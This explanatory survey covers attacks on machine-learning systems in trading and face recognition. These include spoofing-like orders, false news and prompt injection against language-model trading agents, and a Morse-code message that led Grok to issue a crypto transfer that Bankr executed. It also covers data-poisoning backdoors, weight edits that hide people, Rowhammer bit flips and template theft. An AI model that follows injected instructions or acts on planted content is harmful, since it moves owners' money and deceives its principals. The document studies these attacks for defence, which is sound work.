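Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, used a gradient search to choose the misleading orders. Their target models used one minute of order book data to predict whether the price would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds. The input for each hundredth of a second was an average of the ten best buying and ten best selling prices, weighted by the number of shares at each price. An attacker could shift this average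 by adding shares at some of the prices.

The attacker could only add whole shares, and the orders could be worth at most $100,000 in total. The researchers also wrote a simulation that kept each order in the book until a trade took place at its price. The table shows how often the models were right for two of the three companies tested. "Network" is a plain neural network, and LSTM is a type with a memory of earlier inputs.

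| Share and model | No attack | Random orders | Chosen orders | Average capital for chosen orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, linear | 34.7% | 34.4% | 16.7% | $26,808 |
| Ford, network | 36.6% | 33.1% | 7.2% | $24,055 |
| Ford, LSTM | 36.4% | 35.5% | 21.8% | $10,340 |
| Nvidia, linear | 34.2% | 37.5% | 29.0% | $53,805 |
| Nvidia, network | 35.7% | 34.4% | 27.6% | $49,556 |
| Nvidia, LSTM | 37.1% | 35.9% | 35.6% | $5,327 |

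Although the random orders were worth more than $2 million each time, they did much less damage to the Ford models than the chosen orders did. The chosen orders made up at most 0.4% of the shares in Ford's order book.

Nvidia was harder to attack because its shares cost about $180 at the time, compared with $9 for Ford, and fewer of them were traded. An attacker who can only add whole shares has less precise control over the average when each share is expensive.

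Before the attack, the models were only one to four percentage points more accurate than guessing among three answers, which is right 33.3% of the time. Goldblum and colleagues note that profitable models are often only slightly better than guessing. But they built these models as simple test targets, so the results may not carry over to a trading firm's own system.

This version of the attack could not happen in a real market, because the attacker had white-box access, knew the right answer and could see the whole minute of data before choosing the first order. For a more realistic test, the researchers prepared a fixed sequence of orders on past data and used it on new data, including against models they had not used to prepare it. These orders came to about 1% of the order book.

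With Ford shares, these prepared orders produced the attacker's chosen forecast in 9.5% to 40.5% of cases, counting only forecasts that were correct before the attack and different from the one the attacker wanted. The LSTM was the easiest to fool this way, although it had resisted the direct attack on Ford better than the plain network. Its gradient had probably guided the direct attack's search poorly, which made the LSTM look more secure than it was.

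Some of the orders resembled spoofing, although nobody had programmed the search to imitate it. In one example, the orders sat mostly at the edges of the order book, away from the best prices. To make a model forecast a fall, the search placed sell orders, then buy orders, then more sell orders. This sequence made the weighted average look as if it was already falling.

On average, the direct attack cost less than $1, not counting fees. Few orders were filled in such a short time, and the gains and losses on those that were filled roughly cancelled out. But the researchers were replaying recorded data, so other traders could not react to the new orders. In a live market, a faster trader might accept the orders before the attacker could cancel them.

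### Does anyone profit?

Miot (2021), in *Adversarial trading*, built a toy market in which the other traders could react. It had 40 investors and one market maker, a trader who constantly offers prices to buy and sell and adjusts them to the balance of orders. An adversary who did not know the market maker's strategy trained a substitute model on the order book and used it to choose small misleading orders.

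Across 5,000 simulations, the adversary cut the market maker's average profit to 67% of normal. A trader who placed similar orders at random cut it to 71%, so most of the damage came from having any extra orders in the book. The adversary lost an average of about 50,000 units of simulated money. The investors' average loss fell from 4,000 to 2,000.

*Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents* (Ataiefard and Hemmati, 2023) describes an adversary trained to reduce the profits of three automated traders in a more elaborate simulated market. The adversary could only place orders and had no access to the traders' internal workings. It reduced one trader's potential profit by 139.4%, turning it into a loss, and the others' by 93.7% and 85.5%. The least affected trader was a program from an industrial partner.

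These results are stronger evidence of financial damage than a changed forecast, but the adversary had information that a real one might lack. It saw each decision its victim made, whereas Miot's adversary saw only an anonymous order book. Ataiefard and Hemmati argue that many trading platforms publish such decisions. On platforms that don't, an attacker would first have to work out which orders came from the victim.

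### The 2010 flash crash

Misleading market data can also arise without an attack on a learned model. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. Goldblum and colleagues attribute this flash crash partly to unstable behaviour and security weaknesses. A joint report by two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, put more emphasis on one large investor's selling program.

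The program was selling 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. It was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Fast traders bought some of the contracts and began passing them back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster, although few new buyers had arrived. The trades it counted were all real, but volume was no longer a good measure of how much the market could absorb.

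Spoofing also occurred that day. US authorities later accused the British trader Navinder Sarao of placing large false orders in the same futures, and he pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud in 2016. How much his orders contributed to the crash is disputed.

### Limits that catch large errors

Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The incident involved no attacker and no learned component. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, staff had installed new code on seven of eight servers. On the eighth, incoming orders activated an old function that no longer recorded when an order had been filled, so the function kept sending more orders.

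A limit on outgoing orders could have stopped much of this even if no one knew the cause. SEC Rule 15c3-5, already in force at the time, requires brokers with direct access to a market to block orders that exceed set credit or capital limits. They must also block orders that look like mistakes because of their price, size or number of duplicates. The SEC found that Knight's controls did not meet the rule.

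RTS 6, the EU's equivalent for firms that trade by algorithm, has applied since 2018. It requires limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends. A strategy that has run a set number of times must stop until a member of staff restarts it. Firms also need a kill switch that cancels all their unfilled orders at once.

These controls work the same way whether a bad order comes from faulty code, a stolen password or a model fed false data. A price limit can still fail if it takes its reference price from the same altered feed as the alpha model, so the two should use separate sources.

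The controls are much less effective against a change of 0.02%. Suppose a program places 200 orders a day worth $10,000 each, and each costs 0.02% to trade. If an attacker makes the program's forecasts worthless, the program will lose about $400 a day in costs, or $100,000 over 250 trading days. Every order is a normal size and close to the market price, so none breaks a limit. The misleading orders in Goldblum and colleagues' experiment could pass the controls for the same reason. RTS 6 separately requires firms to monitor their own trading for signs of manipulation, but Goldblum and colleagues warn that orders chosen by a search may be harder to recognise than ordinary spoofing.

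An owner who tracks how often the forecasts are right is more likely to notice the damage. If accuracy falls from 67% to 50%, about 100 independent forecasts are enough to make bad luck an unlikely explanation. The owner would still have to find out whether an attack or a change in the market caused the drop. An attacker who altered only a few inputs a day might not lower average accuracy enough for the owner to notice.

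## What changes when a trading program reads news and messages?

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers who had taken over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP) news agency posted a false report that two explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013) reports that phishing attempts on AP's corporate network preceded the hack, and that the Dow Jones share index fell from 14,697 to 14,554, or about 1%. KQED cites a Reuters estimate that the fall briefly reduced the value of the S&P 500 by $136.5 billion. AP and the White House denied the story within minutes, and prices recovered almost as quickly as they had fallen.

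The hackers did not need to alter price data or place misleading orders. Other people made the trades, and anyone who sold at the bottom lost money. A second source, such as AP's own news wire, would have given some warning, since the story never appeared there, according to DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic*. MIT Technology Review's *More Reasons to Clean Up Tweets* (2013) blamed "hair-trigger trading algorithms", but people were reading Twitter too, and the fall in prices does not show how much of the selling came from programs.

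### From headline to order

A trading program can use a language model only to score headlines, for example from −1 for bad news to +1 for good news, while other software combines the scores with a price forecast. Or it can let the model make the trading decision itself, as an agent.

For each decision, the agent receives text containing recent prices, indicators calculated from them, its current holdings, and the latest news and social media posts. It replies in a fixed format with an action (buy, sell or hold), a number of shares, and the prices at which to take a profit or cut a loss. Ordinary code turns the reply into an order and sends it to the broker.

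Private investors gained easier access to such agents in 2026. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, report that Robinhood began letting customers connect other companies' agents to their accounts through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools. They also report that Interactive Brokers and Public.com introduced agents. According to their earlier preprint, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts for agent trading by September.

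### False news against false instructions

Wang and Saxena tested what an attacker could do to such an agent just by posting text in public. Their attacker had no access to the agent and did not know which model it used or what instructions it followed. The simple agent consisted of 130 lines of code around a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with instructions to follow price trends. It made about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks.

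The researchers first recorded the agent's decisions without any false text. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the action or the number of shares. When they repeated the normal decisions 150 times, none changed, so random variation does not explain the results. They acknowledge that this check does not rule out the possibility that adding any block of text, even a harmless one, affects the decisions.

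Prompt injection, which tried to override the agent's instructions, changed 14% of its decisions, while fabricated news changed 62%. Wang and Saxena attribute the gap to the agent's goal. An order to ignore its instructions conflicts with that goal, whereas a report of a company in trouble is the kind of evidence it is supposed to act on. A quarter of the prompt injection attempts tried to misuse tools that this agent did not have, and excluding them raises the success rate to 16%.

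False facts worked best, changing 79% of decisions, while vague claims that the mood had turned against a company changed 51%. A panel of fake technical indicators succeeded 91% of the time when the agent had been about to hold, but only 12% when it had been about to buy, because the real indicators already favoured buying.

Two false reports of about 30 words each changed the trading program's decision for all 15 stocks in all ten repetitions. One said that the chief executive had been arrested overnight, and the other that the finance chief had resigned after admitting that revenue was inflated. The reports still worked every time when the researchers added the company's name. In a separate test on three stocks, adding as many as 240 ordinary headlines didn't weaken the attack. However, a report that named a different company succeeded only 7% of the time, so an attacker has to write for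 a particular stock.

Removing either the mention of an official source or urgent phrasing such as "BREAKING" from the arrest report cut its success rate from 100% to 0%. Wang and Saxena conclude that the agent responds to signs of credibility more than to the claim itself. The evidence for this is weak because they tested each version of the report on one stock, five times. Some of the "source" wording also added information about the arrest. A reader might reasonably take an arrest by federal investigators, or one that halts trading, more seriously than an arrest reported without those details.

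Counting any change as a success is a poor measure of whether the attacker got the trade they wanted. A second set of false reports, each based on a type of event that moves share prices, gives a better measure. In that set, 87% of successful attacks produced the action the attacker intended. Most of the rest made an agent cancel a purchase when the attacker wanted it to sell.

The financial harm is harder to establish. In a two-month simulation on six stocks, each false report that encouraged buying led the agent to commit about $16,000 of its $20,000 buying power. Repeated reports of this kind left it an average of $1,309 better off than without the attack, mostly because one stock rose sharply. Repeated bad news cost it an average of $309. The attacker controlled the trades, but whether they made money depended on how prices moved. To profit, the attacker would also need money to trade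 with.

These results come from a preprint about a deliberately basic agent, and no one placed a real order. They are good evidence that a language model instructed to trade on news may act on invented news, but the 62% is not an estimate of how often invented news would deceive a broker's customers.

### Larger models and teams of agents

Wang and Saxena repeated five of the strongest attacks on two larger models, using five stocks and three runs each. The table shows the share of decisions that changed. Two of the five attacks used false facts, so the false-facts column counts twice in the total.

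| Model | False fact | Negative mood | Fake indicators | Several false sources | All five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 53% | 20% | 53% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 45% |

GPT-4o detected contradictions between fake and real indicators, but it had nothing to check an invented arrest against. GPT-5, which reasons at length before answering, kept its decision to hold two stocks despite false facts about them. On the other three stocks, false facts changed its decision in 33% to 100% of runs. Both of the larger models were vulnerable, but the samples are too small to rank them.

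In these tests, the false item carried a label marking it as adversarial, which a real attacker would be unlikely to include. When the researchers placed unlabelled false reports among the ordinary headlines, the reports changed 46% to 72% of decisions by four models from three companies. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had ignored every labelled report but acted on 46% of the unlabelled ones. A model that seems immune in a test may therefore only be responding to the label. The researchers made this comparison only for false news, but prompt injection might also work better without a label.

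Some trading systems divide the work between several agents. On eight stocks, with one attack of each type, the researchers compared a single agent with three kinds of team:

- A single agent changed its decision in 75% of runs.
- A news analyst reporting to a risk evaluator, who advised a trader, cut this to 28%.
- Three analysts reporting to an aggregator, who advised a trader, cut it to 9%.
- Three analysts who debated for two rounds before a trader decided left it at 74%.

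The false story appeared in at least one intermediate agent's output in every run. The aggregator turned it into a cautious summary, and the trader usually did nothing. The debate, by contrast, made it look as if three analysts agreed on the story.

A team that ignores all dramatic news would also score well on this test. Wang and Saxena checked that the team with an aggregator traded as often as the single agent under normal conditions, but both traded only one of the eight stocks. The experiment does not show whether the team would act on a true report of an arrest.

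One of their proposals is to let an agent act only on claims that the company has signed, such as a numbered SEC filing. That would exclude most rumours, including true ones, and official channels can carry false reports too. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026), a preprint on language models that make forecasts, cites a case from May 2015. Somebody filed a false takeover offer for the cosmetics company Avon on EDGAR, the SEC's public filing system, and Avon's shares rose 20%.

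### Hidden text and false tools

Wang and Saxena's false reports were ordinary, readable sentences. In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) altered real headlines in ways that people would not see. Their trading program used a language model to score headlines and a neural network to forecast prices. In a 14-month simulation with ten large US stocks and $1 million, the program returned 19.2% with the news and 7.9% without it. The attacker could alter headlines about one company on a single day.

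One method replaced letters in the company's name with Cyrillic letters that look the same. FinBERT, a language model trained on financial text, then failed to link 99% of the headlines to the right company. The other method hid the words "losses and layoffs" in the headline's web code, where the model reads them but a browser does not display them. This changed the score of about 66% of headlines from good to bad.

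On average, a one-day attack reduced the 14-month return by 3.7 percentage points with altered letters and 3.2 points with hidden text. Each method caused its largest loss, 17.7 points, on the same day and with the same stock, Tesla. Altering the letters in headlines about Nvidia a day later would have raised the return by 4.6 points. A missed or mistaken trade changes how much money the program has for later trades, so the eventual loss depended heavily on how the market moved afterward.

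The effect of the attack varied widely between models. Altered names changed the return by only 0.5 points on average with OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that often recognised the Cyrillic letters. Models trained specifically for finance were among the most vulnerable, although two of them had earned the highest returns without an attack.

Software can fix part of this weakness by cleaning up a headline before the model reads it. Rizvani and colleagues wrote a filter that converts the Cyrillic letters back, and it stopped all of their altered names. An attacker could switch to other look-alikes, such as a vertical bar in place of the "l" in "Google", which a filter cannot always replace without damaging genuine headlines. No such filter would stop Wang and Saxena's arrest report, because it contains no altered characters.

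Attackers who can get inside the system have more options. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) corrupted parts of trading agents one at a time, including their news, tools, instructions and records of past trades. The agents started with $5,000 and traded about 100 stocks over one simulated month, without trading costs. An agent that chose its own tools earned 7.8% without news, 11.6% with real news and 5.3% with coordinated false stories.

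An agent that followed fixed steps earned 5.8% despite the false stories, close to its normal result. It had only 27% of its money invested on average, which limited the damage any bad decision could do. Yan and colleagues attribute its stability to this kind of built-in restraint, not to an ability to recognise false news.

In another test, they gave the agent a fake tool server that worked normally until a set date, then supplied false prices and posts. The agent bought shares during the fake crash and sold everything the next day, when the false prices recovered. As with the dishonest routers, the flaw was an ordinary one: nothing in the system checked who supplied the data.

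A false headline can also lead to an ordinary computer break-in. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* examined the published code of seven trading-agent designs. Two of them, ContestTrade and FinRobot, ran code written by the language model directly on the owner's computer, without isolating it. If the model followed an instruction in a headline, the attacker's code could run there too. None of the seven designs had a loss or position limit that worked independently of the model.

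### Two thefts around Bankr

Bankr is a bot that trades cryptocurrency on instructions written in everyday language, including posts on X. It was involved in two separate thefts in May 2026.

Early in the month, someone sent a message in Morse code to Grok, xAI's chatbot. Grok responded by posting an order to transfer funds, and Bankr carried it out. An earlier version of Bankr had a filter against this, but a new version left it out.

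The learned weakness was in Grok, which turned a stranger's message into an order without detecting what the order would do. Decoding Morse is a normal request for a chatbot, and the decoded text would have been harmless if no other program had acted on it. Bankr had an ordinary software flaw. It treated a public post as permission to move money, and its developers had lost an existing protection in an update. They could require the wallet's owner to confirm each transfer, which would protect the wallet however Grok was tricked.

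On 19 and 20 May, thieves drained 14 wallets. Accounts of the cause differ, and the similar timing is not enough to assume that they repeated the Morse code trick. They may have persuaded a language model to issue the transfers, as in the first theft, or used stolen keys or logins, in which case the model may have played no part. The theft is evidence that money held through a trading bot can be stolen, but it cannot be attributed to prompt injection until the cause is settled.

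### Would many agents move a market together?

A false report does more damage if many traders act on it at once. AI agents may be especially likely to do this because many of them read the same news and use one of a few models. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* notes that the Bank of England has warned that AI agents could cause a market meltdown, and that US lawmakers sent the SEC 13 questions about the issue in June 2026.

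The preprint tested how similar the decisions of three newer models would be when each was given a holding of 300 shares and a headline saying that the company was under SEC investigation. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases. When they sold, they nearly always sold the whole holding. The headline named a regulator but gave no source, so newer models may not need all the signs of credibility that GPT-4o-mini did.

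The models disagreed more about the AP tweet. DeepSeek sold in 99% of cases, while Luna almost always held and usually responded that the report needed confirmation. Gemini sold in only 28% of cases when the tweet named Barack Obama, often because it identified the 2013 hoax, but in 96% when the researchers changed the name to "the President". Its apparent caution came from identifying that particular hoax, so it would not help against a new one.

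Wang and Saxena then used these measured decisions in a simulated market. Each agent held 300 shares worth $100 each and made a decision every four minutes. Other traders bought when the price fell below the share's true value. Wang and Saxena counted a fall of at least 5% below that value as a crash. The table shows how often the SEC headline caused a crash, using DeepSeek's decisions except where three models were mixed.

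| Condition | 200 agents | 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Standard market | 93% | 100% |
| Three models mixed | 92% | 100% |
| Five different investing styles | 4% | 100% |
| Headline reaches half the agents | 0% | 100% |
| Twice as much buying by other traders | 0% | 100% |
| Agents decide every 1 to 10 minutes | 0% | 13% |

With 400 agents, which together held 120,000 shares, the price fell by an average of 9.6%. A separate selling program in the simulation had the same number of shares but lowered the price by only 2.6%. It spread its sales over ten minutes, while the agents sold within four, faster than other traders could buy.

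Timing therefore mattered more than using the same model. When the agents ran on different schedules, 400 rarely caused a crash, but 600 did in 97% of runs. Real agents do not share a clock, so the standard market probably overstates the danger. It was also so thin that selling $12 million of shares over ten minutes had a noticeable effect. It took about 1,500 agents to crash a market five times as deep. That is about 1% of the accounts Robinhood reported, but those agents would all have to hold the same stock and react the same way.

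The trading pause that US exchanges impose after sharp price moves never started in 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. It compares the price with its average over the previous five minutes, and that average fell along with the price. A rule that froze the agents' orders after a sudden fall worked much better, reducing the average drop to 1.1%. Automatic selling at a 3% loss, a common way to protect a single investor, made things worse. In 400 of 450 simulated shocks, it made the price fall by more than half, because each round of sales pushed more agents past the 3% limit.

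Outside the simulation, the evidence is less direct. The preprint cites a study in which ten language-model forecasters in a prediction market provided only as much information as about 1.4 independent ones. That supports the idea that models make similar mistakes, but forecasters do not push down a price by selling. The AP tweet shows that one false report can move the whole US market for a few minutes, but it came years before anyone could connect a language model to a brokerage account.

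## Can a model be sabotaged in advance or made to reveal its data?

An attacker who gains access to the training data or the stored model can plant an error in the model in advance and exploit it later. Other attackers leave the model unchanged and try to steal information, such as the faces it was trained on, the templates of enrolled users or the model itself.

### Glasses that open the door

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) planted a backdoor in a face recogniser without access to the model or the rest of its training data. They digitally added the same purple sunglasses to pictures of various people, labelled every picture with one target's name and put them into the training set. The pictures had little in common except the glasses, so the model learned to give the target's name to faces wearing them.

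The attack used 57 poisoned pictures in a collection of about 600,000 pictures of 1,283 people. The model then mistook other people's faces for the target about 90% of the time when the glasses were added. Its accuracy on normal faces was between 97.5% and 98.0%, compared with 97.83% for a model without poisoned data. Other glasses never triggered the backdoor.

Fifty-seven pictures are less than 0.01% of the collection, but they would make up more than a tenth of a typical target's pictures, because the collection had fewer than 500 per person on average. A reviewer who looked through the target's pictures would have a fair chance of noticing the poisoned ones. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues made the glasses 80% transparent in the training pictures. The purple sunglasses still worked over 90% of the time when the attacker later used them at full strength, but large black-framed glasses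 worked only 7.25% of the time.

The backdoor was less reliable with real sunglasses. The researchers photographed five people wearing them, and had to add real photographs of other wearers to the training data as well as edited ones. With 40 poisoned pictures, the backdoor worked in every photograph for two of the five people. For the other three, it still failed in some photographs even with 200 poisoned pictures.

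Simple checks of the training data did not reveal the poisoned pictures. The number of pictures per person already varied too much for the extra ones to stand out, and discarding the 5% of pictures that differed most from the average removed none of the poisoned ones. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) later reproduced the sunglasses backdoor with altered pictures of 180 people, and reports an attack success rate of 100% and 97.8% accuracy on normal faces. It also reproduced a backdoor in a speech recogniser.

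### Hiding one person from the model

These face recognisers chose a name from a fixed list, so the target had to be somebody in the training data. Phones and passport gates compare embeddings instead, and their users enrol after training. *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir, 2023) showed how to attack such a model by editing its last layer, without further training.

To hide a person, they collected some photographs, calculated the average direction of the person's embeddings, v, and removed that direction from every embedding, y, that the model produces:

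new y = y − (y · v) × v

Here v has length 1, and y · v measures how far y points along it. Two photographs of the same person might have a similarity of 0.7 because both embeddings point largely along v. Removing that shared part leaves only the differences between the photographs, such as pose and lighting, and the similarity falls to near zero. Similarities between photographs of other people barely change, because the model, a version of FaceNet, uses 512 dimensions, and an unrelated embedding has on average only 1/512 of its squared length along any one direction. A similarity of 0.7 between two pictures of someone else would fall to about 0.699.

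To make the model confuse two people, the researchers removed the direction that separates those people's average embeddings, which made the averages coincide. They then stretched the embeddings slightly along the new shared direction to bring the two people's pictures closer together.

The last layer multiplies its input by a table of numbers, and the attacker can multiply the edit into that table. The altered model has the same design and size as the original and needs no malicious code in its file.

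Zehavi and colleagues altered a facial recognition model to hide ten celebrities, one at a time. The model failed to match two pictures of the hidden person in 97.02% to 98.31% of cases. In another test, it matched Morgan Freeman with Scarlett Johansson 98.47% of the time. In most experiments, its accuracy on everyone else fell by less than 0.05%. With printed glasses, impersonation was much less reliable than dodging. In these tests, impersonation and dodging worked about equally well because the attacker changed how the model represents both people and neither had to wear anything.

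The attacker needs the model's weights and photographs of the people involved, but no training data or access to the finished system. They could download a public model, edit it and republish it as an improved version. The attack then depends on somebody using that version.

### Why accuracy tests miss both

A model with the sunglasses backdoor can get the same score on an accuracy test as a clean model, because the test uses ordinary pictures, which seldom include the attacker's glasses.

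The edited model fails on ordinary pictures too, but only on those of the chosen people. If a test used equal numbers of photographs of 10,000 people, failing on every photograph of one chosen person would lower the score by 0.01 percentage points. Most tests would not include that person.

Shops or border agencies could look for hidden people by checking that the model matches two different photographs of everyone on their watchlist. A merged pair is harder to find, since the second person could be anybody. Many backdoor detectors search for a trigger pattern, which Zehavi and colleagues' attack doesn't have. Their edit does leave the last layer with one dimension fewer than normal, which a mathematical check can detect, but they also describe a version that avoids this.

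### Changing a model in memory

An attacker can alter a model while it runs, even if it was clean when its owner tested it. Computer memory stores each bit as a small electrical charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads certain rows so rapidly that charge leaks from cells in neighbouring rows, which can turn a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. The program never writes to those cells, so the usual limits on which memory a program may change do not prevent the attack.

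Changing one bit can greatly change a weight because computers store weights in a form of scientific notation, with some bits for the digits and others for the exponent. In the 16-bit format, changing the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, used this effect on an NVIDIA A6000, a graphics processor (GPU) common in workstations and available from cloud providers. They found eight bits they could flip and tried four of them on five image classifiers. Two of the flips changed the highest exponent bit and cut accuracy from as much as 80% to less than 0.5%. The other two changed the digits and had almost no effect. These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, though eight attempts were usually enough to destroy a model's accuracy.

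The attacker had to run their own program on the same GPU as the victim, and error correction had to be off. The researchers found no bit flips on two other GPUs, an A100 and an RTX 3080. The victim would also notice quickly, because the classifier would almost always be wrong.

Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, describe OneFlip, a less noticeable attack that plants a backdoor by flipping one bit. In their example, the flip changes a weight in the last layer from 0.75 to 1.5. The weight normally multiplies a small value, such as 0.1, so the change adds only 0.075 to the result. The attacker then designs a trigger pattern that raises that value to 10, making the product 15, which is enough to force the attacker's chosen answer.

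The backdoor worked 99.6% of the time on average and lowered normal accuracy by 0.06%. The tests used pictures of objects and traffic signs, so they do not show how well it would work on faces. An accuracy test before the attack would miss the backdoor because the bit has not yet flipped. A later check of the model file would also miss it because only the copy in memory has changed. Reloading the file would remove the backdoor, unless the attacker flipped the bit during the final stage of training and the owner saved the result.

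Li and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the model's weights, has a few sample inputs and can run a program on the same machine. The attack's website, OneFlip, suggests that malware or a shared server could provide that access, and says that most DDR3 and DDR4 memory is vulnerable. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers conclude "the practical risk remains low" because companies often keep their models secret and sharing a machine with one may be difficult.

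Two attacks published in 2026 give an intruder much more control. In *GPUBreach*, published in May, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) flipped a bit in the tables that determine which parts of GPU memory a program may use, which let their program read and change all of that memory. By altering one instruction in an NVIDIA mathematics library, they cut models' accuracy from as much as 80% to zero. The weights were unchanged, so checking them would not have revealed the cause. The attack still worked only with error correction off, but the researchers found two cloud providers that left it off by default.

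NVIDIA recommended switching error correction on. In September, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed that this was not enough. Error correction can repair one wrong bit in a small group and detect two, but when three are wrong it may produce another wrong value. On the A6000, the new method produced about 114,000 bit flips per gigabyte with error correction off, compared with 16 for *GPUHammer*. With error correction on, it caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each one forced a restart. The researchers also gained control of the system, partly because the GPU kept using damaged data for about ten milliseconds after detecting an error.

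The tests covered four GPUs of one generation, all with the same type of memory, so the result may not apply to the largest AI data centres, which use a different type. These attacks exploit a hardware flaw, which retraining the model would not repair. An owner who doesn't let strangers run programs on the model's machine is safe from these attacks unless malware gets onto it.

### The insider at Two Sigma

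An employee may be able to change a model even if the memory has no flaw. On 11 September 2025, a US court unsealed an indictment against Jian Wu, a former researcher at the hedge fund Two Sigma, which trades mainly by algorithm. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025), prosecutors accuse him of secretly manipulating investment models to make their returns look higher and increase his pay. The SEC also sued him and says the conduct took place between November 2021 and August 2023.

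Caixin Global's *Chinese Ex-Employee of US Hedge Fund Two Sigma Faces Fraud Charges* (2025) reports that Wu made unauthorised changes to at least 14 models, causing clients $165 million in harm, and was paid about $23 million for 2022. It also says he made more changes after the firm discovered the scheme. These details come from an AI-generated summary, but the $165 million matches the amount the SEC said in January 2025 that Two Sigma had repaid to clients. The SEC fined the firm $90 million at that time, partly because the firm had known of weaknesses in its models since 2019 and did not address them until August 2023.

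If the allegations are true, Wu did not need to hide his changes from a performance test, because they made the models look better on it. A firm can guard against this by requiring a second person to approve each change to a model's parameters and by keeping a record that researchers cannot edit. The charges remain unproven. West Side Spirit's *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud* calls Wu a fugitive, so a trial may be a long way off.

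### What a finished model gives away

Attackers who want information can often get it through a model's normal answers.

| Attack | What it recovers | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Model inversion | A likeness of someone the model can name | The name and the model's confidence scores |
| Template reconstruction | A face that matches a stored embedding | The embedding, and a way to run the model that made it |
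| Membership inference | Whether a certain record was in the training data | The record and the model's scores |
| Model copying | An imitation of the model, or its exact weights | Many queries, or access to its memory |

Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015) demonstrated the first of these on faces in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*. They began with a blank picture and adjusted it step by step to increase the model's confidence that it showed a certain person. The same kind of search produces adversarial examples, but here the change did not have to be small. People who saw the best results could pick the right person from a line-up as much as 95% of the time.

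The models were small, could recognize only 40 people and were trained on similar, mostly frontal photographs. The search recovers an image that the model associates with a name, which is closer to an average of the person's pictures than to any one of them. Later attacks search only among realistic faces made by an image generator. Their results look more convincing, but some of the detail may come from the generator rather than from the person's photographs. Fredrikson and colleagues found that rounding the confidence scores made their attack much less effective.

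Stored embeddings reveal more because each describes one person's face in detail. In *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates*, Mai, Cao and colleagues (2018) ran many faces through a recogniser and trained a second network to turn the embeddings back into pictures. They did not need to know how the recogniser worked. At a false match rate of one in a thousand, 95.20% of the reconstructed faces matched the photograph the embedding came from, and 58.05% matched a different photograph of the same person. The second figure better indicates how often an attacker could use a reconstructed face to log in elsewhere, though a phone or bank would normally use a stricter threshold. Image generators have improved much since then. *Arc2Face* (2024), for example, produces realistic portraits directly from the embeddings of a widely used face model.

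Membership inference tests whether a model was trained on a particular example, using the fact that models tend to be more confident about examples they trained on. It could show that a company had used someone's photograph without permission. It works best on models that have partly memorised their data and is much weaker on models trained on huge collections. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained many comparison models to make the attack as strong as possible. In realistic settings, a randomly chosen training text scored higher than a randomly chosen new one less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is weak evidence about any one text. The result may not apply to facial recognition models.

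An attacker can copy a simple model with school algebra. A linear model with 40 input features has 40 weights and one constant, so an attacker who submits 41 suitably different inputs and reads the exact scores can solve 41 equations for the 41 unknowns. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) used this idea against commercial prediction services in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. To copy a large network, the attacker usually trains a substitute model on the network's answers. The substitute is approximate but may be good enough for preparing adversarial examples.

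Trading models are harder to copy by querying them because outsiders can't submit inputs and read the forecasts. Outsiders see at most the firm's orders, which also depend on its execution rules and current holdings. An employee or intruder could steal the model itself. So could an attacker with the control of a shared GPU shown in *GPUBreach*, which also used that control to read a language model's weights from memory. Such theft gives an exact copy, and query limits would not prevent it.

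### Why a stolen template is worse than a stolen password

A website can check passwords without storing them. It stores a hash of each password, which is the output of a calculation that is easy to do and very hard to reverse, and compares it with the hash of whatever the user types. This works only because the user types exactly the same password each time. Embeddings of the same person vary from picture to picture, and even a tiny difference produces a completely different hash. A face or voice system therefore has to store embeddings in a form it can compare, which a thief may also be able to use.

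People also cannot change their face or voice after a leak the way they can change a password. A thief can replay stolen embeddings or use them to make fakes. If two databases contain embeddings from the same model, the thief can also compare them to find the same person in both, even under different names.

NIST's guidelines do not treat biometrics as secrets, since many people have photographs and videos online and a criminal may be able to imitate them without a stolen template. A stolen database is still useful because it can contain millions of people, including some with no public photographs, and may link each face or voice to a name and an account. The thief then doesn't have to find these people one at a time.

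### How far template protection helps

Encryption protects the database if someone steals only the disk, but not if an intruder controls the running computer, as the attack on Windows Hello showed.

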